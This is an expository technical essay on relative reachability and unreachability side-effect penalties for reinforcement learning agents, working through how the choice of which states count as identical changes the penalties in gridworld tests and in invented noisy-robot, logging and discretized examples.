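# How relative reachability penalties depend on when two states count as the same

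## What relative reachability measures, and how it works in gridworlds

Relative reachability measures how many options an artificial agent has closed off by acting. A group at DeepMind proposed it in 2018 to discourage side effects. It compares the set of states the agent could reach if it had done nothing with the set it can reach now. The more states that are missing from the second set, the more reward the agent loses.

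Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, defines a side effect as a disruption of the agent's environment that is unnecessary for achieving its objective. If a robot carrying boxes across a room smashes a vase it could have walked around, that is a side effect. Breaking eggs is not a side effect for a robot making an omelette, because the omelette requires it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had already proposed a toy test for side effects, in which an agent is given a simple goal, such as moving a block, with many vases in the way. The test is whether the agent learns to avoid the vases without being told to. Learning this without being told is the hard part, because a designer can write "do not break the vase" into the objective but cannot write a clause for every object in the building.

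### The setting

The usual model for such agents is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how likely each next state is given the current state and action, and a rule for assigning rewards. A state is a complete description of the world at one moment, as represented in the agent's model. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy that collects a lot of reward.

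One of the actions has to be "do nothing", often written noop. On a small grid this means standing still. Krakovna conceded on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, that it is less clear what doing nothing would be outside toy environments. If the agent is driving a car, doing nothing leads to a crash, which is a poor standard for judging the agent's actions.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, a paper they revised in 2019, treat a side effects penalty as two separate choices. One is a baseline state b, with which to compare the agent's present state s. The other is a measure of deviation d(s; b), a number for how far s has departed from b in the respects that matter. At each step the agent then receives

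reward − β × d(s; b)

where β sets how heavily the penalty weighs. This is a price and not a ban, for a reason. A flat ban on irreversible actions would forbid the omelette no matter how much anyone wanted it. With a price, the large reward for the omelette can outweigh the eggs, while the few steps saved by walking through the vase do not outweigh the vase.

Three baselines recur in this literature. The starting state baseline sets b to the state in which the agent began. The inaction baseline sets b to the state that would hold now if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise inaction baseline, which sets b to the state that would hold if the agent had acted as it did until its latest step and then done nothing.

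Each baseline has a known fault. The starting state is easy to know, but using it penalizes the agent for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands. The inaction baseline fixes this but can encourage the agent to undo its own work. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt may collect the reward and then put the vase back, because the vase is broken in the baseline. The stepwise version removes this incentive, but Krakovna later argued on AXRP that it also discourages useful corrections. Once the agent has opened the front door to go shopping, the open door becomes the default, and the agent is penalized for closing it.

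### The formulas

Reachability, R(x; y), says how well the agent can get from state x to state y. In its discounted form it is

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ^N]

where N is the number of steps the policy takes to arrive in y from x, E is the average over chance, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If y is three steps away for certain, R is γ³. If the agent can never arrive, N is infinite and R is 0. If it is already there, N is 0 and R is 1. The undiscounted form ignores the time taken and is just the highest probability, over all policies, of ever arriving. As γ approaches 1 the discounted form turns into the undiscounted one.

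Relative reachability penalizes repairable damage only when reachability is discounted. Suppose the agent knocks the vase over and could glue it together again. The intact vase is still reachable, so the agent receives no penalty without discounting. Discounting adds a small penalty because the repair takes steps, which makes the intact vase less reachable than it would have been.

The simplest penalty one can build from R is the unreachability penalty:

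UR(s; b) = 1 − R(s; b)

Unreachability (UR) depends only on whether, and how fast, the agent can get to the baseline state. Once the agent can no longer reach it, UR stays at its maximum of 1, whatever else the agent destroys, so breaking a hundred vases gets the same penalty as breaking one. Krakovna calls this a "what the hell effect".

The relative reachability penalty looks at every state, and not only at the baseline:

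RR(s; b) = (1/|S|) × Σ over all states y of max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

For each state y, the loss is how reachable y would be from the baseline minus how reachable it is now. The "max" sets negative differences to zero, so gains can't offset losses. The penalty is the sum of these losses divided by |S|, the number of states. An agent that destroys a dish of sushi and puts a vase in its place may have as many options as before, but the penalty still counts every sushi state it has cut off.

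### Two vases

The paper works through an example small enough to compute by hand. A room holds two vases. The agent's task is to do nothing, but it has a separate action for breaking each vase. There are four states: s1 (both whole), s2 (only vase 1 broken), s3 (only vase 2 broken) and s4 (both broken). Broken vases stay broken. The baseline is s1, and the agent breaks vase 1, which puts it in s2.

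| Target state | R from the baseline s1 | R from the present state s2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, both whole | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| s2, vase 1 broken | γ | 1 | 0 |
| s3, vase 2 broken | γ | 0 | γ |
| s4, both broken | γ² | γ | 0 |

The losses add up to 1 + γ, and dividing by the four states gives a penalty of (1 + γ)/4. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the penalty is 1/2, because the agent has lost access to two of the four states. In the rows for s2 and s4, the agent has moved closer to the target, but this does not reduce the penalty.

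If the agent then breaks vase 2, it ends in s4 and can reach only s4. The undiscounted penalty rises to 3/4, and the discounted one to (1 + 2γ)/4. UR is 1 after the first vase breaks and still 1 after the second.

Krakovna and colleagues also compute the penalty when the baseline is s3, where vase 2 would have broken anyway, and the agent is in s2, with only vase 1 broken. The penalty is 1/4, which comes only from losing access to s3. The agent isn't penalized for losing the state with two whole vases, because it couldn't have reached that state from s3 either.

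### Where the identity of states comes in

None of this arithmetic can start until someone has decided which situations count as one state. The decision enters the formula at three points.

It enters with R(y; y) = 1. The agent gets full credit for a state when it is in that state, and under exact matching this means that very state, with no difference at all. Arriving next door earns nothing. (The same paper has a variant that gives partial credit for similar states, but the gridworld experiments do not use it.)

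Which states count as the same also affects the sum, because every distinction in the model adds terms. In the example, breaking vase 1 makes two states unreachable because the model records whether vase 2 is broken. If the room also has a lamp that the agent can switch on and off at will, each of the four states splits into two, and breaking vase 1 makes four states unreachable.

The division by |S| also makes the penalty depend on which states count as the same. The lamp doubles both the number of states and the number lost, so the undiscounted penalty is 4/8, which is still 1/2. The penalty is unchanged only because the lamp splits every state in two. A model that records how many vases are broken, but not which ones, has three states. The agent loses one of them by breaking a vase, so the penalty for the same damage is 1/3.

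In the first version of the paper, the penalty was the total of the losses, not divided by the number of states, so the lamp would have doubled it. The revised version takes the average, and later accounts have followed it. For example, *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of such measures, defines relative reachability as a weighted sum in which each state has the weight 1/|S|.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), a follow-up by Krakovna and others, offers a reason to give every state the same weight. Side effects matter because someone may later want the agent to do something else in the same room, and nobody knows yet what that will be. If each state is equally likely to be the goal of a later task, then in a deterministic world without discounting, RR is the chance that a task the agent could have done from the baseline is now impossible. In the two-vase room,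 that chance is one half after the first vase breaks.

So the definition of relative reachability does not distinguish desirable states from undesirable ones. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which builds on a descendant of the idea, loosely describes it as a penalty for losing access to *desirable* states. Krakovna and colleagues suggested weighting states differently, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback, but left that to later work.

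### How the experiments computed it

The tests use gridworlds, which *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes as two-dimensional grids of cells, like a chess board. The agent occupies one cell and moves to neighbouring ones. The paper's grids measure at most ten cells by ten. Each has a reward function, which the agent observes, and a performance function, which the agent does not observe and which captures what the designers actually want, including safety. The grids serve as a minimal check, because an algorithm that misbehaves in such a small environment is unlikely to behave well in a factory.

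Krakovna and colleagues ran a tabular Q-learning agent on these grids. This kind of agent stores an estimate of future reward for each pair of state and action in a table, and updates the matching entry after each move. In the revised experiments, each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 20 random seeds.

In the first version the penalties had come from full knowledge of the environment. In the revision the agent learns R from the moves it has seen. At the outset R(x; x) is 1 for every state, and R(x; y) is 0 for every pair of different states, as if the agent could go nowhere. Then suppose it observes a move from s to s′. For any state x that leads to s, and any state y that s′ leads to, there is now a route from x to y: the known route to s, one step, and the known route onward from s′. Its value is

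R(x; s) × γ × R(s′; y)

and if this beats the old entry for R(x; y), it replaces it. This is a shortest-path calculation that grows as the agent explores.

The rule suits a deterministic grid, where a move that worked once will work again. It also relies on the agent returning to states already in its table, since two pieces of a route can be joined only when one ends in exactly the state where the other starts. On a board with a few dozen arrangements, this happens all the time. The penalty does not cover the loss of states the agent has not yet encountered, because the table has no record that they were reachable, so the agent can still cause side effects while it is learning.

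### The Box test

The main test comes from the suite by Leike and colleagues and is based on the puzzle game Sokoban. A box stands between the agent and its goal. The agent can push the box by walking into it but can't pull it. The agent loses 1 point of reward per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal.

The short way takes five steps and earns 45, but it pushes the box down into a corner, where it can't be moved again. The long way takes seven steps and earns 43, and it pushes the box to the right, where it can still move. An agent with no side effects penalty always takes the short way because it earns two more points. The hidden performance function subtracts 10 for a box in a corner, so the short way scores 35 and the long way 43. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) still uses this test with the same numbers.

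UR does not fix this under exact matching. The push to the right is the reversible one, since the agent can walk round to the far side in four moves and push the box back to where it was. But the agent is then on the far side, and the box blocks the only passage back to the cell where the agent began. Exact matching counts the agent's position as part of the state, so the starting state can never be reached again.

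So R(s; b) is 0 and UR is 1 after either push, to the right or into the corner. The penalty therefore gives the agent no reason to take the longer path, and it takes the shorter one. UR scores 0 with every baseline on the paper's scale, where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired.

RR gets the test right, and a count on the map shows by how much. The map has eleven open cells. From the start the agent can bring about 60 different arrangements of itself and the box. After the push into the corner it can bring about 10, all with the box in that corner. After the push to the right it can still bring about 47. Without discounting, and with the starting state as the baseline, this gives:

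| After the push | States lost, of 60 | UR | RR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Into the corner | 50 | 1 | 0.83 |
| To the right | 13 | 1 | 0.22 |

Of the 13 states lost by the safe push, three have the box in its old place and the agent on its original side, which is the loss that makes UR fail. The other ten have the box jammed in the bottom corner, and they are lost because the agent can no longer get above the box to push it down there. Most of the penalty for the safe push is therefore for losing the ability to do what the test is meant to prevent. RR gives the right answer here because the penalty for pushing the box into the corner is far larger, not because RR treats the corner itself as bad.

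The penalties also depend on which states are counted. MASA's *Sokoban*, a current software port of the test, codes the state as four coordinates, two for the agent and two for the box, each with six possible values. This gives 1,296 codes, many of which put the box inside a wall or on top of the agent. Dividing by 1,296 instead of 60 shrinks the two penalties to about 0.04 and 0.01. The corner penalty is still nearly four times the other, but β would have to be more than twenty times as large to have the same effect.

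UR might fail because it is a bad measure or because of an accident of the map. Leike and colleagues describe the desired behaviour as preserving the option of moving *the box* back, and don't say where the agent should stand afterwards. If a state recorded only the box's position, the safe push would be reversible and the push into the corner would not, so UR could tell them apart. Krakovna granted on AXRP that one might call the result an artifact of a toy environment, but said it reflects something real, namely that irreversibility comes in degrees. That seems right, because nearly every useful task changes something permanently, and a penalty that reaches its maximum at the first such change cannot discourage a second.

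In the first version of the paper, relative reachability reached the best score of 43 for every β between 0.05 and 2, so its success did not depend on a precise choice of β. A rival penalty, based on how far the agent and the box had moved from their baseline positions, failed at every β. It penalized moving the box one cell down as much as moving it one cell to the right. Turner and colleagues separately tested relative reachability on the same puzzle, using an agent that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model, and their findings broadly agree with the paper's. They gave every state its own reward function, worth 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, which makes relative reachability a special case of their own attainable utility penalty.

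### The Sushi test

Unlike the Box test, where nothing moves unless the agent moves it, the Sushi test has an environment that changes on its own. A dish of sushi moves one cell to the right along a conveyor belt after each of the agent's actions, and a person eats it when it reaches the end. The agent's task is elsewhere on the grid. It can knock the sushi off the belt but should not.

RR produces this interference when the baseline is the starting state. Many sushi states are reachable at the start, but none are once the person eats the sushi, and RR then penalizes the agent as though it had eaten the sushi itself. The agent gets a smaller penalty if it takes the dish off the belt. Either inaction baseline removes the problem, because the person eats the sushi in the baseline too, so the agent has no loss to prevent.

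UR with the starting state baseline does not show the same fault, even though it also measures loss against a world with uneaten sushi. After one action the belt has moved the dish by a cell, and the agent cannot return it to the head of the belt with everything else as it was. The starting state is therefore unreachable whether or not the agent interferes, and UR stays at its maximum throughout. A constant penalty per step only gives the agent a reason to finish quickly, so it goes to its goal and leaves the sushi alone.

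The agent passes for the wrong reason, and Krakovna has described the result on AXRP as an artifact of the gridworld. Krakovna reported that in the first version of the test, an agent with a penalty for losing the starting state failed by taking the sushi off the belt. That version offered no reward for anything, and the learning had trouble converging. The revised version added a goal for the agent to reach. The penalty had nothing useful to measure in either version, because the starting state was lost as soon as the belt first moved.

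RR works better when the agent can no longer reach the starting state, because that state is only one term in the sum and the terms for other states still vary with what the agent does. This helps only if the agent can reach some of those other states.

### Beyond the grid

Both tests are tiny. A full table of R has an entry for every ordered pair of states, so it has 3,600 entries for the 60 arrangements of the Box test and about 1.7 million for the 1,296 codes of its software port. Adding one more movable object with 36 positions would make the port's table roughly 1,300 times larger. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), which presents a larger side effects benchmark, says that relative reachability needs further research before anyone can apply it to environments with large, changing state spaces.

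Krakovna and colleagues wrote that relative reachability in its exact form is "not tractable for environments more complex than gridworlds". It requires the agent to know all the states, compute reachability between every pair of them, and simulate what would have happened if it had done nothing. They suggested computing the penalty over a set of representative states instead, but left open how to choose them.

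## A robot with noisy motors: exact matching when no state recurs

An agent on a small grid keeps returning to the same few arrangements, but a robot with real motors may never be in the same state twice. The effect of exact matching on UR and RR then depends on why states don't recur. A simple invented robot is enough to work out the main cases. Its numbers come from applying the formulas of Krakovna and colleagues, not from results in their paper or any experiment.

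The robot drives along a straight line, and the stretch that matters is 10 metres long. It starts at the 2-metre mark and has to get past the 7-metre mark, which earns 50 points and ends the run. At 5 metres there is a vase on a wobbly stand. The robot can drive slowly, up to 3 metres in one move, or fast, any distance in one move. Driving fast past the vase knocks it down and breaks it permanently. The robot loses 1 point for each move and none for standing still. Driving fast takes one move and earns 49 points, while driving slowly takes two and earns 48, so a robot with no side effects penalty breaks the vase.

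A state records the robot's position and whether the vase is whole. Nothing changes unless the robot acts, so the baseline is the robot at 2 metres with a whole vase. Reachability is undiscounted throughout. RR divides by the number of states, which doesn't work here because a line has infinitely many positions. The natural replacement is an average over states, with every position on the 10-metre line equally likely and the vase equally likely to be whole or broken.

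### Noise-free motors

With perfect motors the penalties work. After a slow move the robot can drive back to exactly 2 metres, so UR is 0. It can still reach every other position, with the vase whole or broken, so RR is also 0. After the fast run it can reach every position, but only with the vase broken, so UR is 1 and RR is 1/2. Under RR the fast way earns 49 − β/2 and the slow way still earns 48, so the robot spares the vase if β is above 2. Under UR, β only has to be above 1.

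So having infinitely many states isn't a problem by itself, because a robot with a perfect motor can still reach the single point on the line that exact matching requires.

It matters that the robot can make moves of any length. If it could only move in exact multiples of 10 centimetres, it could stop at only 101 of the infinitely many positions. A random position would have zero probability of being one of them, so RR would be 0 even after the vase broke. Averaging over only those 101 positions restores the right answer, but it turns the line into a gridworld.

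### Noisy motors

Suppose each move misses its target by a random Gaussian (bell-curve) error with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. A robot aiming for the 2-metre mark might stop at 2.0071 or 1.9958 metres. It has about an 8% chance of landing within a millimetre of the mark, so it needs a dozen or so tries on average to get that close. Its chance of landing exactly on the mark is zero, because the bell curve spreads the probability over a continuous range and leaves none for any single point. The chance that at least one try succeeds is also zero, however many tries the robot makes.

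UR is therefore 1 after any displacement, so a robot that has rolled a centimetre gets the same penalty as one that has broken the vase. The penalty has saturated, meaning that it stays at a fixed level whatever the agent does next. The fast way, which breaks the vase, earns 49 − β, and the slow way, which takes two moves, earns 48 − 2β. The fast way always earns 1 + β more, so no value of β makes the robot drive slowly. Once β passes 49, the robot does best to stand still. UR with the starting state baseline saturated in the same way in the Sushi test.

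RR errs in the opposite direction. From the baseline, the only state the robot has any chance of occupying exactly is the one it is already in. Every other state has a reachability of 0 from the baseline, so no action can reduce it. A single state has no weight in an average over infinitely many, so RR is 0 after both the slow move and the fast run. The robot therefore gets no penalty for smashing the vase, and no choice of β can change that because β multiplies zero.

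Repairing RR as before, by averaging only over states that the baseline can reach, turns a penalty that is always 0 into one that is 1 after every move. The baseline can reach only itself here, so the sum has a single term, 1 − R(s; b), which is UR.

Any error spread smoothly over a range has the same effect as the bell curve. But if the motor made no error in one move out of ten, the robot could keep trying until it reached the exact position, and the noise-free numbers would return. A robot that drives against a wall stops in the same place every time, so UR would work if the robot's baseline is to be parked there. RR would still be 0, because the wall makes only one position repeatable.

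Researchers who train agents to reach many goals have met the same difficulty. As *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains, the usual reward in a continuous space is 1 when the agent is within a distance ε of the goal and 0 otherwise. As ε shrinks to zero, so does the value of any policy with randomness. The paper lets the reward for an exact hit become infinitely large, which means working with probability densities instead of probabilities. A density measures how concentrated arrivals are around a point, and it can be any number from zero up. Using densities works for training, but a density could not simply replace R, because UR, which is 1 − R, could become negative, and there would be no fixed scale for setting β.

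### Getting close without arriving

Control theory, the mathematics of steering physical systems, has a case where a target is approachable but impossible to hit, with no noise at all. Take a metal rod and a heater that acts on only half of it. The state is the rod's whole temperature profile, which has infinitely many details. A textbook, *Control in finite and infinite dimension* (2023), defines three things that the heater might be able to do in a given time:

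- **Exact controllability:** it can bring the rod from any profile to any other.
- **Approximate controllability:** it can bring the rod from any profile to within any distance ε of any other, however small ε is, as long as it is above zero.
- **Null controllability:** it can bring the rod from any profile to exactly zero everywhere.

The rod is approximately controllable and null controllable in any length of time, but it is never exactly controllable, because heat smooths out differences. *Time-iteration methods for controllability* (2026) works through a rod with the heater on its right half. Whatever the heater does, the profile on the left half becomes infinitely smooth as soon as any time has passed, so it can never match a target with a sharp jump there, say from 20 degrees to 80. The heater can produce a slope so steep that no thermometer could distinguish it from the jump, but under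 exact matching this still counts as missing the target.

For a linear system with finitely many coordinates, such as the noise-free robot's position, exact and approximate controllability coincide. They can differ only when the state has infinitely many coordinates, and even then they need not. An ideal vibrating string, unlike the rod, does not smooth away the details of its motion. The same textbook proves that such a string, fixed at one end and moved at the other, is exactly controllable once a wave has had time to travel its length and back.

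Whether this affects UR for an agent that controls the heater depends on the baseline. *Reachable states and holomorphic function spaces for the 1-D heat equation* (2019) studies a rod heated from both ends. The rod is not exactly controllable either, but the set of profiles it can reach is the same from every starting profile, however much time is allowed. That set includes the profile the rod would have had without the agent, because the rod reaches it with the heater off. The agent can therefore still reach that profile exactly after any amount of heating, so UR with the inaction baseline is 0. This is the right value, because heating the rod doesn't stop the agent from reaching any profile it could reach before.

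The agent can even make the rod's profile match that of an untouched rod at a chosen moment. *Time-iteration methods for controllability* shows that the difference between two such rods obeys the same equation as a single rod, so an agent that can drive any profile to zero can drive the difference to zero. With the starting state baseline, however, if the starting profile has a jump in it, UR is 1 as soon as any time has passed, even if the agent never turns the heater on.

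RR for heating the rod is also 0, which is again the right result. But suppose there is a vase next to the rod. If the average runs over random temperature profiles as jagged as Brownian paths, the reachable profiles have no weight in it, so breaking the vase again adds no penalty.

### A log that nobody can erase

In this variant the robot's motors are perfect again, so "slow" always moves it 3 metres forward and "fast" 6. The state now includes a permanent log, which gains a dated entry at every time step: "nothing", "slow" or "fast". The battery lasts three steps, so a log has at most three entries. There is one empty log, 3 with one entry, 9 with two and 27 with three, for a total of 40, including those in which the robot drives on past the mark. Since the motors are perfect, the log determines where the robot is and whether the vase is whole, so there are also 40 states.

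Of these logs, 13 begin with "nothing", 13 with "slow" and 13 with "fast". If the robot's first action is a slow move, it can then reach only the 13 states whose logs begin with "slow". From the baseline, it could have reached the 13 that begin with "nothing". The two sets do not overlap, so every state reachable from the baseline counts as lost, and RR is 13/40. Driving fast instead loses the same 13 states, so RR is again 13/40.

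This holds whenever the two sets have no state in common. R(s; y) is then 0 wherever R(b; y) is above 0, and the formula reduces to

RR(s; b) = (1/|S|) × Σ over all states y of R(b; y)

The right-hand side no longer contains the present state s, so the penalty depends on what the agent could have done from the baseline, not on what it did. UR is also constant, at 1 in both cases, so both penalties have saturated, RR at a level below 1. The starting state baseline gives a different value, 27/40, which is also the same for both actions.

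When the battery life is short, the robot is penalized less for acting late, because the baseline has few states left to reach by then. The lowest-penalty way to finish the task is to wait for two steps and drive fast on the third, which still breaks the vase even though RR is only 1/40.

If the log listed movements without their times, the two sets would overlap, because a robot that had waited could make its slow move later and end up with the same log as one that had moved at once.

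The log represents any lasting record of what the agent did, such as an odometer reading or scuff marks on the floor. In the extreme case, the state is the entire history of what the agent has seen and done. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) starts from such histories and notes that none ever repeats. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats this as the crucial difference between history-based problems and other infinite-state problems in the literature. Both works deal with it by mapping histories to a more manageable set of states, so they give up exact matching.

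Alexander Turner, the first author of *Conservative Agency*, raised a physical version of the problem in *Worrying about the Vase*, a June 2018 post written as TurnTrout. Turner argued that a literal implementation of relative reachability would fail in the real world, even with unlimited computing power and a perfect simulator of the universe, because entropy may prevent the universe from returning to exactly the same configuration. Turner added that the relative reachability paper did not propose the literal version and left a more tractable one to future work.

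Turner's remark leaves open which way the penalty would fail. A robot crossing a room pushes air molecules aside, and the disturbance spreads without fully disappearing. If the simulator tracks every molecule and has no randomness, the air acts like the log, and RR gives the same penalty for doing anything. If the simulator has smooth random noise, RR is 0 whatever the robot does. Entropy also rises while the robot stands still, so with the starting state baseline, UR would reach its maximum before the robot moved.

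### Reachability from a table

So far the robot has known R, but the gridworld agent had to build its table of R from the moves it observed. However, Krakovna and colleagues took the baseline state from a perfect model of the environment, so the baseline can be a state the agent has never visited.

Suppose the noisy robot has made 10,000 moves and landed on a new position each time, which gives its table about 10,000 states. Suppose also that its motors tremble when idle, so that the position it would have had after doing nothing is a new one too. The table contains no routes out of that baseline. R(b; y) is 1 for the baseline itself and 0 for everything else, so the robot can lose one state at most:

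RR(s; b) ≤ 1/|S|

That is about 0.0001 for both a slow move and a smash. The largest β in the gridworld experiments was 300, which would make the penalty 0.03 points, compared with 1 point for a single move. The penalty also shrinks as the robot gains experience, because every new position increases |S|.

The result reverses if the baseline is a state the robot has visited often. Suppose every training run begins at exactly 2 metres, the motors stay still when idle, and that starting state is the baseline. The table then has routes from the baseline to all 10,000 positions where the robot has ever stopped, but none from the robot's present position, which is new. Nearly every state therefore counts as lost, and RR is close to 1 after any move. This is an error, because the true value of RR with noisy motors is 0, and it arises because the learning rule treats each chance landing as a repeatable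 route.

Exact matching causes problems for learning as well as for the penalty. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* notes that when histories never repeat, no learning method based on how often the agent visits each one can work. The robot's table of expected rewards has the same problem, because the robot has no experience of a position it has never been in. *Learning Successor States and Goal-Dependent Values* (2021) describes a related failure in agents that pick a random goal state and learn from a reward for matching it. The agent sometimes gets the reward in a finite table, but in a continuous space the reward eventually vanishes.

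For the invented robot, the penalties after its first move are:

| Version | UR after a slow move / the fast run | RR after a slow move / the fast run | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise-free motors | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0.5 | Drives slowly and spares the vase, if β is above 1 (UR) or 2 (RR) |
| Noisy motors | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | Breaks the vase; under UR with a large β, stands still |
| Permanent log | 1 / 1 | 0.325 / 0.325 | Breaks the vase, or stands still if β is very large |
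| Learned table, baseline never visited | 1 / 1 | 0.0001 / 0.0001 | Breaks the vase; under UR with a large β, stands still |
| Learned table, baseline visited often | 1 / 1 | about 1 / about 1 | Breaks the vase, or stands still if β is large |

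## Dividing the world into cells: how the count of states sets the penalty

The noisy robot never returns to exactly 2 metres, but it can easily get back to somewhere between 2 and 2.1 metres. Discretization divides a continuous or very large state space into a finite number of cells and treats each cell as one state, so the agent has reached a state once it is anywhere in the cell.

Suppose the designer cuts the robot's 10-metre line into 100 cells, each 10 centimetres wide, and also records whether the vase is whole, which makes 200 states. A robot that aims for the middle of a cell misses the cell less than once in a million tries. After a slow move it can still reach all 200 states, but after the fast run it can reach only the 100 with a broken vase. RR is therefore 0 for the slow move and 1/2 for the fast run. These are the same values as with perfect motors, so the penalty no longer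 vanishes under noise.

Without discounting, narrower cells give the same result, because the robot can keep trying until it hits the right one. When discounting is used, each extra try raises the penalty. At γ = 0.99, the value Krakovna and colleagues used in their discounted tests, UR after a harmless slow move is 0.01 with ten-centimetre cells and about 0.2 with millimetre cells, which take the robot about 25 tries to hit.

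The width of the cells matters less than how many of them the designer gives to each kind of situation.

### Whole vases and broken ones

Suppose a vase has k whole states and m broken ones. The whole states are colours, and the agent can repaint the vase at will. The broken states are arrangements of the debris, which the agent can also change at will. It can smash a whole vase but can't mend a broken one. From a whole vase it can reach all k + m states, and from a broken one only the m broken states. Without discounting, smashing the vase loses k states out of k + m:

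RR = k/(k + m)

This formula and the other vase calculations that follow come from applying Krakovna and colleagues' definition to an invented case. The formula is not in their paper.

| Whole states, k | Broken states, m | RR for smashing the vase | Smallest β that protects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 10 |

The last column uses the robot's earlier rewards, where driving fast past the vase earns one point more than driving slowly. If β is 5, the robot spares the vase when the model has nine colours and one kind of debris, but smashes it when the model has one colour and nine kinds of debris, even though the damage is the same.

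A uniformly fine grid tends to give a low penalty for breaking an object, because there are far more ways for the object to be in pieces than to be whole. If a whole vase can stand on any of 100 patches of floor, and each of its ten shards can lie on any of the same patches, then there are k = 100 states with the vase whole and m = 100^10 = 10^20 states with it broken. The penalty for smashing the vase is then about 10^-18.

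The penalty also depends on how much control the agent has over the pieces. With one whole state and nine broken ones, RR is 0.1 if the agent can freely rearrange the pieces after smashing the vase. If it can choose how the vase falls but can't move the pieces afterwards, smashing the vase makes the whole state and the eight other arrangements unreachable, and RR is 0.9. If the pieces fall at random and stay there, each arrangement had only a one in nine chance of being reached before the vase was smashed, and RR is about 0.19.

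The counts also affect how much a second broken vase adds. With several identical vases, all whole in the baseline, the penalty after smashing j of them is

RR = 1 − (m/(k + m))^j

With nine colours and one kind of debris, the penalty before multiplying by β is 0.9 after the first vase breaks and 0.99 after the second. At a β of 5, the second vase adds less than half a point, so a robot that has already smashed one will smash another to save a single move. Relative reachability was meant to fix nearly the same problem in UR. With one colour and nine kinds of debris, each vase adds very little, though the second adds almost as much as the first.

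### Even splits, uneven splits and weights

As with the lamp in the two-vase room, splitting every state into the same number of states doesn't change the penalty. If the model also records which of 100 cells the agent is in, and the agent can reach all of them whether or not the vase is whole, then k and m both grow a hundredfold and k/(k + m) stays the same. The penalty changes when the model records a detail that exists only while the vase is whole, such as its glaze, or only once it is broken, such as the layout of its shards.

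Krakovna and colleagues proposed weighting states differently because people value access to some states much more than others. With weights, the penalty becomes

RR = Σ over all states y of w(y) × max(R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0)

where w(y), the weight of state y, replaces the uniform 1/|S|.

Weights can make the count irrelevant. Suppose the weights add up to 1 and the whole states have a total weight of W, whether there are nine colours or one. The penalty for smashing the vase is then W in both cases. This works only if a designer who splits a cell divides its weight among the new cells. Suppose the whole vase and the debris each have a weight of 0.5, and the designer splits the debris into nine cells. If each new cell gets 0.5 and the designer rescales all the weights to add up to 1, the penalty for smashing the vase drops from 0.5 to 0.1.

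Choosing W is harder. To assign it by hand, a designer has to know in advance that whole and broken are the groups that matter, and work out the relevant groups for every other object in the building, which a general penalty was meant to make unnecessary. Human feedback could supply the weights instead, but nobody can judge 10^20 arrangements of shards one at a time. People would have to judge kinds of state, which again requires a way of grouping them. Weights also have no effect on R. If a wrong value of R makes the loss of a state zero, it stays zero whatever weight the state has.

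### Wear that stays inside a cell

A change that stays inside one cell adds no penalty, even if it is permanent. Suppose a robot drags a cart across a wooden floor, and each trip adds one point of wear on a scale from 0 to 100 that nobody can polish out. The model divides the scale into ten cells of ten points each. After nine trips the floor is still in its original cell and the robot can reach all ten cells, so RR is 0. The tenth trip moves the floor into the next cell. The robot can no longer return the floor to its original cell, so RR jumps to 0.1.

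With the stepwise inaction baseline, the robot receives the whole penalty on the tenth trip and again receives none on the eleventh. If the floor had already had nine points of wear, the robot would have received a penalty of 0.1 on the first trip. It could also put nine points of wear on each of fifty new floors without any penalty.

Cutting the scale into 100 cells would spread the penalty evenly, at 0.01 per trip. It would also give the floor ten times as many cells, making the whole state space ten times as large.

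### False paths through a merged cell

Merging states can also make permanent damage look repairable. Suppose a vase can be in one of four states: whole and empty, whole and full of water, in shards, or glued back together. The glued vase has cracks and leaks, so the robot can't fill it. The robot can reach all four states from the whole vase but only the last two from the shards, so the undiscounted penalty for smashing the vase is 1/2.

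Now suppose the robot's camera is too coarse to show cracks, so the whole empty vase and the glued one fall into a single cell, "standing". The robot learns its table of R by joining the moves it has observed, as in the gridworld experiments. In one move, it glued shards together and arrived in "standing". In another, it started in "standing" with a whole vase and filled it with water. The learning rule joins the two moves into a route from shards to a vase full of water. No such route exists, because the first move ends at the glued vase and the second starts from the whole one.

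In the table, every cell is now reachable from every other, so RR for smashing the vase is 0. With γ at 0.99, it is 0.007, compared with 0.50 for the four separate states. Most of the error comes from joining states in the robot's model. If the robot had a perfect model of the four states and used the three cells only as targets, it would find that it could never fill the vase again, and RR would be 1/3.

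A stricter rule for linking cells does not help. Under this rule, one cell leads to another in the table only if every state in the first cell can make the move. "Standing" then no longer leads to a full vase, because the glued vase can't be filled. This removes the false path, but it also makes the full vase look unreachable from the baseline, so its loss doesn't count and RR is still 0. To count the loss, the robot has to distinguish the whole vase from the glued one.

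*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem in a program that explores video games. The program keeps an archive of cells, each with a route from the start of the game. When it finds a better route to a cell, it does not change the other routes that pass through that cell. The new route might arrive in a different state within the cell, and the rest of an old route might not work from there.

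False links do less harm in some other safety methods than in a table of R, where they can make a smashed vase look mendable. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for building shields, which are rules that restrict an agent to safe actions. It defines one cell as leading to another if any state in the first can lead to any state in the second. The shield permits an action only if every cell the action might lead to is safe, so a false link can only make the shield stricter.

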